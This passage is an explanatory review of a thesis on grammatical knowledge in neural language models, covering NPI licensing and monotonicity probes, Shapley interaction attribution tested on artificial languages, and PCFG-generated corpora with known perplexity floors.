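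Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), Oba and colleagues added sentences with invented words to the training text. The models learned from direct evidence but failed to generalise from indirect evidence. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a much larger filtering study, which removed up to 5.6 billion tokens. Given Oba and colleagues' result, it asks whether the earlier filtering results reflect genuine generalisation. The results may conflict because invented words appear only in the few added sentences, whereas the words of a filtered construction appear in many other places in the training text.

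*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found no consistent effect of direct evidence in either LSTMs or Transformers. Models even improved at forming questions when the direct evidence was filtered out, perhaps because the filter had removed the more complex sentences. Such results weaken the claim that learners need direct examples of a rule, though Baroni's warning about the networks' own biases applies here too.

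Dai and colleagues also found that models can score well even when their knowledge is fragile. Their Transformers scored 82% on NPIs after "only", but the score fell 42 points more when the influential sentences were missing than when random sentences were missing.

### What models know about "any"

"Mary didn't eat any cookies" is acceptable, but "Mary ate any cookies" is not. Linguists explain the difference by monotonicity, which concerns the inferences a sentence allows. If Mary didn't eat cookies, she didn't eat chocolate cookies. Replacing a general term with a more specific one keeps the sentence true, so the position after "didn't eat" is downward monotone. The position after "ate" is upward monotone, because "Mary ate chocolate cookies" implies "Mary ate cookies" but not the reverse. As a good approximation, NPIs such as "any" are acceptable only in downward monotone positions. The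 more valid people find the inference from the general term to the specific one, the more acceptable they find "any" in the same position.

In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021), which became Chapter 6, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues tested whether LSTMs also connect NPI licensing with monotonicity. They took sentences with nine kinds of environment that allow NPIs and paired each sentence with a similar one that doesn't allow them. A probe trained on the model's internal state just before the NPI could tell downward from upward monotone environments with 97% accuracy. When the researchers trained the probe on eight environments and tested it on the ninth, it scored above 90% for five of the nine, but only 66% for superlatives.

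The probe might have detected only that a word like "any" often comes next. To test this, the researchers trained new models on text containing none of 40 NPIs, and the probe still reached 95%. These models must have learned to separate the two kinds of environment without seeing those words, which is the chapter's strongest evidence for an abstraction that doesn't depend on counting NPIs.

The researchers then asked whether the models use this information to predict NPIs. An LSTM has a set of output weights for each word in its vocabulary, and the better those weights match the model's current state, the more probable the word becomes. The probe is a set of weights of the same length, so the researchers could rank all 50,000 words by how similar their weights were to the probe's. Eleven NPIs had a median rank of 9. The information that identifies a downward monotone environment is therefore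 almost the same as the information that makes an NPI more probable. But in the test sentences, the downward monotone environments are exactly those that allow NPIs, so the ranking can't show which of the two properties the model represents.

In the final experiment, the researchers removed NPIs from one kind of environment at a time. For adverbs, they deleted sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but kept "Mary rarely ate cookies". They then tested whether the model still assigned an NPI a higher probability after "rarely" than after "sometimes", and repeated the ranking.

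| Environment | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, NPIs removed there | Median NPI rank, full text | Median NPI rank, NPIs removed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ("rarely") | 88% | 81% | 14 | 35 |
| Conditionals ("if") | 80% | 65% | 1,121 | 6,634 |
| "No" | 93% | 89% | 16 | 622 |
| "Not" | 82% | 69% | 28 | 1,152 |
| "Only" | 84% | 74% | 449 | 1,418 |
| "Every" | 79% | 69% | 206 | 1,509 |
| Embedded questions ("whether") | 85% | 83% | 82 | 297 |
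| Simple questions ("Did the boy ever …?") | 72% | 68% | 14,124 | 28,670 |
| Superlatives ("oldest") | 76% | 72% | 1,248 | 3,288 |

Accuracy stayed above the 50% expected by chance in every environment, so the models could extend what they had learned from eight environments to the ninth. The ranking results also dropped, and by more than the "slightly" that Jumelet reports. For "not", the median rank went from 28 to 1,152. That is still far better than the chance level of about 25,000, but much of the close match evidently came from training on "not" and NPIs together. In simple questions the match was poor from the start and then disappeared. Jumelet's explanation is that no single word like "not" signals a question, so the model has to recognise the structure of the whole sentence.

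The study covers only LSTMs, and the results for "only" in Chapter 5 are a reason to doubt that Transformers would do as well. It also doesn't show that the models can make the inferences themselves, such as the one about chocolate cookies. They could be grouping the environments by some other shared property, a possibility Jumelet leaves open. Still, the networks learned a grouping close to one that semanticists had proposed, which gives the theory some support.

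NPIs remain difficult for some newer models in some languages. In *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual collection of NPI minimal pairs, six models averaged 80.7% in Slovak, compared with 90.3% for Slovak agreement in MultiBLiMP.

### Memorisation and generalisation together

In the final chapter, Jumelet finds it hard to reconcile the adjective study, where counts explain most of the models' behaviour, with the filtering studies, where models generalise. Perhaps examining the training text more closely would show that the generalisations also rely on memorised patterns, or perhaps adjective order is a special case because it involves neighbouring words.

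The results conflict less than they seem to. Nearly all the adjective pairs were familiar to the fully trained models, whereas filtering tests what happens when familiar examples are missing. The Pythia models also generalised to unfamiliar adjective pairs. A model may rely on counts when it has them and use broader patterns otherwise. Jumelet notes that people also reuse familiar word combinations.

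Jumelet proposes to test this by deleting every sentence with two adjectives before a noun and training a new model. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) describes a similar experiment on the choice between "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog". Small models trained without either construction still showed human-like preferences based on phrase length, though direct examples also influenced models' preferences.

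## How can we tell whether an interpretability method finds real structure?

Most of the experiments so far compared the probabilities a model gives to different sentences. Researchers use attribution and probing to learn how a model arrives at those probabilities, but for models trained on natural text they have no correct answers to check the results against. If a method finds no trace of a grammatical rule, the model may not have learned the rule, the method may have missed it, or fluent English may not require it.

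Chapters 7 and 8 of the thesis therefore study models trained on artificial languages, whose rules the experimenters know. The aim is to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, rather than how plausible it sounds.

### How words interact

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, which became Chapter 7, test methods that measure feature interactions. A feature interaction is the part of a model's output that depends on two or more input words together, beyond what each adds alone. Suppose a model rates film reviews (these numbers are invented). "Good" alone scores 2, "not" alone scores −0.5, and "not good" scores −1.5. The separate effects add up to 1.5, so the interaction is −3. For two words i and j, the calculation is:

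interaction = v(both) − v(only i) − v(only j) + v(neither)

Here v is the model's output when the words in brackets are present. The result also depends on which other words are present, so Shapley interaction methods, which come from game theory, repeat the calculation for every possible selection of the other words and average the results. This is slow because a sentence of 14 words has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 versions with different words removed. The study uses two such methods, the Shapley Interaction Index and the Shapley-Taylor Interaction Index.

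Group Ablation needs less computation because it removes both words at once and measures the change in output, without subtracting their separate effects. Archipelago instead keeps a group of words and removes the rest. The Hessian method uses second derivatives to measure how a tiny change to one word's numerical representation alters the effect of a tiny change to another's. This fails when the model assigns a probability so close to 1 that tiny changes make no difference. Integrated Hessians addresses this by adding up the derivatives along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

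Most of these methods have to replace a removed word with something. Deleting "is" from "This movie is great" leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Many researchers use a row of zeros or a padding symbol, but a model may behave erratically on input so unlike its training text. Another option is to draw replacements from real text, either by frequency alone or to fit the remaining words.

### Languages with known rules

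To compare the methods, Jumelet and Zuidema trained very small networks to tell well-formed strings of symbols from strings with one symbol changed. They report results for LSTMs and say they observed similar ones for Transformers. Each network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test strings. The researchers argue that no shortcut could achieve this and that the network must have learned the rule that makes a string well-formed, so a faithful method should find strong interactions between the symbols that the rule connects.

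In the simplest language, the first two symbols must match, so "aabcb" is well-formed and "cabcb" is not. Suppose the network outputs 1 for a well-formed string and 0 for any other. Replacing either the first or the second "a" alone with "b" gives 0, but replacing both gives "bbbcb" and an output of 1. The interaction between the first two symbols is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For the first and third symbols it is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the third symbol never affects the output.

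The Average Relative Rank scores such results. For each symbol that the rule connects to another, it ranks the symbol's interactions from weakest (0) to strongest (1) and records the correct partner's rank. A perfect method scores 1, and random interactions score about 0.5.

Scores on this language ranged from 0.30 to 0.83 when the replacements were zeros. When the replacements came from other strings, both Shapley methods scored 1.00. Archipelago scored 1.00 with replacements from ill-formed strings but 0.24 with replacements from well-formed ones, while Integrated Hessians scored 0.31 with ill-formed strings and 1.00 with well-formed ones.

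The second language consists of nested round and square brackets, such as "([])". The Shapley Interaction Index scored 0.555, barely above chance, when removed brackets were replaced with zeros, but 1.000 when each was replaced with its counterpart of the other type, such as "(" with "[". Changing the type of only one bracket in a pair makes the string ill-formed, while changing both keeps it well-formed, so the connection between them is easy to detect. But choosing this replacement requires knowing that the two types are interchangeable, which is part of the rule the method should uncover.

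Replacements chosen to fit the remaining brackets scored 0.989 without that knowledge. Jumelet and Zuidema could find these replacements by generating every string of the language up to a certain length. For English, the replacements would have to come from another language model.

A third language, described in an appendix of the thesis, consists of palindromes. The scores of the Shapley Interaction Index on all three languages, and on the English test described below, were:

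| Replacement for removed symbols or words | First two match | Brackets | Palindromes | English (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.70 | 0.555 | 0.472 | 0.746 |
| Fixed swap | – | 1.000 | 0.933 | – |
| From whole well-formed strings | 1.00 | 0.921 | 1.000 | – |
| Drawn singly, by frequency | – | 0.876 | 0.804 | 0.714 |
| Drawn jointly from the corpus | – | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.696 |
| Fitted to the remaining symbols | – | 0.989 | 1.000 | – |

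The best replacement varies even among the artificial languages, and so does a method's performance. The plain Hessian scored 0.93 on the first language but 0.413 on the bracket language.

The low scores with zeros are hard to interpret. Perfect accuracy shows how a network treats strings of real symbols, but not how it responds to zeros. A method might score badly even if it faithfully describes the network's odd response to them.

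### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then tried the methods on RoBERTa, a masked Transformer further trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They compared the results with dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for example, "sugar" depends on "mixed", and the first "the" depends on "sugar". A method scored well if it found strong interactions between each word and the word it depends on.

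Group Ablation with padding scored highest, at 0.757. Zeros had done badly as replacements on the artificial languages but were now the best choice for both Shapley methods. Group Ablation fell to chance level (0.518 and 0.491) when the replacements were words drawn from real text.

Jumelet and Zuidema use the term "Attribution Generalisation problem" for the difficulty of carrying results from small, controlled settings over to large language models. They allow that their own results could mean either that the artificial languages failed to predict which methods work on English, or that the predictions were right and RoBERTa relies on dependency structure less than expected. In the second case, a method could score poorly because it was faithful to the model. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because nobody knows which interactions RoBERTa uses. Jumelet and Zuidema also think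 it is too early to conclude that artificial tasks can't predict results on natural language.

Even 0.757 may overstate how much syntax the methods found. Words tend to depend on nearby words, so a method that merely favoured those would beat chance. In the sentence about the sugar, ranking words by nearness would score about 0.72. Group Ablation scored 0.93 on that sentence, but the sentence was chosen as an example of a high score. Jumelet and Zuidema compare their averages only with chance, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from nearness.

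Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues measured interactions between words in GPT-2 and BERT in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (2024; a later version appeared in 2025 as *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*). They found that distance was the dominant factor, with nearby words interacting much more strongly. To control for this, they compared only pairs of words that were equally far apart. Wherever they found a significant correlation, words closer together in the dependency tree interacted more, and the relation was stronger in BERT than in GPT-2. This is better evidence that interactions reflect syntax, although the team tried only padding as a replacement for removed words.

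Another control for natural text is to destroy its structure and run the same method again. *StructLens* (2026) builds trees from a model's internal representations. In the middle layers, these trees connected more stretches of neighbouring words. This pattern weakened when the words were shuffled, so the method alone doesn't produce all of it. But the control can't show whether the trees are correct, because checking that requires text with a known grammar.

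### A grammar with 2.5 million rules

In *Transparency at the Source*, the basis of Chapter 8, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) set out to create such text on a larger scale. They used a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rewriting rules, each with a probability, that generates sentences together with their tree structures. One rule might turn "sentence" into "noun phrase + verb phrase", and others might turn "noun" into particular nouns. A program starts from "sentence" and applies rules, chosen at random according to their probabilities, until only words remain.

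"Context-free" means that a rule's probability depends only on the category it rewrites, not on the surrounding words. A simple PCFG can record that "dog" is a noun and "bark" is a verb, but not that dogs bark more often than cats do. To recover some of this information, the researchers used an older technique that repeatedly splits categories into narrower ones and keeps the splits that make the original text considerably more probable. Applied to 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books, the technique turned 96 categories into 718. The final grammar has 2.5 million rules, of which 2.22 million produce individual words. The researchers used it to generate 7.5 million training sentences, or 97 million tokens (words and punctuation marks).

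Because they know the probability of every sentence, they can calculate the lowest perplexity any model could reach on average. If a source chooses between two equally likely words, even a perfect model has a perplexity of 2. Any error in the model's probabilities raises the perplexity. Nobody can compute this minimum for natural text because the true probabilities are unknown, as *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes.

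We don't know the lowest perplexity a model could reach on each language, which also complicates the dispute over impossible languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found lower perplexity for some altered languages than for the real ones, but points out that the altered word order may be more predictable. A more predictable language would get a lower perplexity even if models learned all the languages equally well.

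For a causal model, an existing algorithm computes the probability that a sentence begins with given words. Dividing the probability of the first five words by that of the first four, for example, gives the probability of the fifth. For masked models, Jumelet and Zuidema derived a new formula:

P(word | rest of sentence) = Σⱼ βⱼ × αⱼ / Σₖ αₖ

The sum covers every category j that could fill the gap. αⱼ is the probability that the grammar generates all the other words with category j in the gap, and βⱼ is the probability that category j then becomes the hidden word. Take "She saw her ___", where the hidden word is "duck", and suppose only two categories fit (the numbers are again invented):

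- **Noun:** α = 0.0006, and nouns become "duck" with probability 0.002.
- **Verb:** α = 0.0002, and verbs become "duck" with probability 0.004.

The noun's share of the total α is 0.0006 / 0.0008 = 0.75, and the verb's is 0.25. The probability of "duck" is therefore 0.75 × 0.002 + 0.25 × 0.004 = 0.0025.

### How close the models came

The researchers trained small versions of five well-known Transformers, each with 9.5 to 15.6 million parameters. The lowest achievable perplexity is 63.9 for masked models and 183.1 for causal models, which have less context.

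| Model | Type | Perplexity | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masked | 71.9 | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa | Masked | 71.8 | 12.4% |
| DeBERTa | Masked | 71.1 | 11.3% |
| GPT-2 | Causal | 192.8 | 5.3% |
| OPT | Causal | 194.2 | 6.1% |

The causal models came closer to the floor even though their task is harder. They also learned more slowly. Masked models showed little improvement beyond about 500,000 training sentences, while causal models kept improving. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, likewise found that GPT-type models learned deeply nested artificial grammars better than BERT and DeBERTa. The size of the gap in the thesis is less certain because the causal models had more parameters and, since the algorithm was slow, their results come from only 1,100 tokens.

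The floor is also slightly inexact, because the researchers kept only sentences of 6 to 25 tokens, a limit the grammar doesn't have. A model could do slightly better than the grammar by learning that sentences never end before the sixth token.

Coming close to the floor also doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the whole grammar. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained small Transformers on nested parentheses until their average error was very low, then tested them on longer and longer strings. Predictions stayed accurate when the extra parentheses were closed but got worse as the number of open ones grew, although the correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in both cases. Deep nesting is so rare in the training data that it hardly affects the average, so a model 5% above the floor could still fail on rare structures. The same caution applies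 to the "perfect" bracket networks in Chapter 7, which used strings of at most 20 symbols.

### What the models had learned

Because Jumelet and Zuidema knew the true probabilities, they could track what DeBERTa learned during training. Its predictions for punctuation and pronouns were close to the grammar's from early on, while other word classes took longer. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that punctuation depends more on position than on context, since most sentences end with a full stop. Schulz and colleagues found that their models improved on all parts of a grammar in parallel, instead of mastering simple parts first as children do. The two findings are compatible, because a model can improve on all parts at once and still finish learning some sooner.

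The researchers also trained a probe to identify the grammatical category of each word from DeBERTa's internal states. They tested it on words it hadn't been trained on, so memorising each word's usual category wouldn't help. Its accuracy settled at around 90% after 40% of the model's training, and the information was available from about the third of eight layers upwards.

The probe was less confident of the right category where DeBERTa's word probabilities were further from the grammar's (a correlation of −0.51). Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that a model must represent word categories to predict well, but a correlation can't establish this. DeBERTa may handle some words poorly overall, for instance because they are rare, which would hurt both the probe and the predictions. As with the NPI probe in Chapter 6, a stronger test would be to erase the category information.

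### How much does the artificial text resemble English?

The generated text is realistic in some respects. Its word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few words are very common and most are rare, and its word sequences resemble those of the original books more closely than a simpler PCFG's do. But its sentences are shorter on average, and although some are almost normal, such as "Her mouth wasn't very close", many make no sense, such as "Josh kept departing thirty hundred alibis no king".

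Models trained on the original sentences from the books had much lower perplexities (41.1 for DeBERTa and 115.0 for GPT-2) than those trained on sentences generated from the grammar, even with only a fifteenth as many training sentences. Real text contains cues from meaning and topic that the grammar lost. Without those cues, models have to rely more on syntax. This may explain why category information stayed strong in DeBERTa's upper layers, while it fades in the upper layers of BERT models trained on natural text. An interpretability method might therefore find syntax more easily in models trained on the grammar's sentences than in a model of real English.

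Jumelet doesn't test the interaction methods on Chapter 8's larger grammar. He calls such a test the natural next step, and suggests varying the grammar's complexity to see how faithfulness changes as models become less accurate. The Shapley methods would first need a faster approximation, because a 25-word sentence has about 34 million versions with different words removed.

Jumelet also concedes that feature interactions may have been the wrong choice. Mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's own components, was still new when the work began in 2021, and its methods may have less trouble with faithfulness. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2025) applies Shapley values to attention heads, the components of a Transformer that pass information between words. Its results support the idea that models contain subnetworks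 corresponding to linguistic theory. But researchers who switch off a component must still choose what to replace it with.
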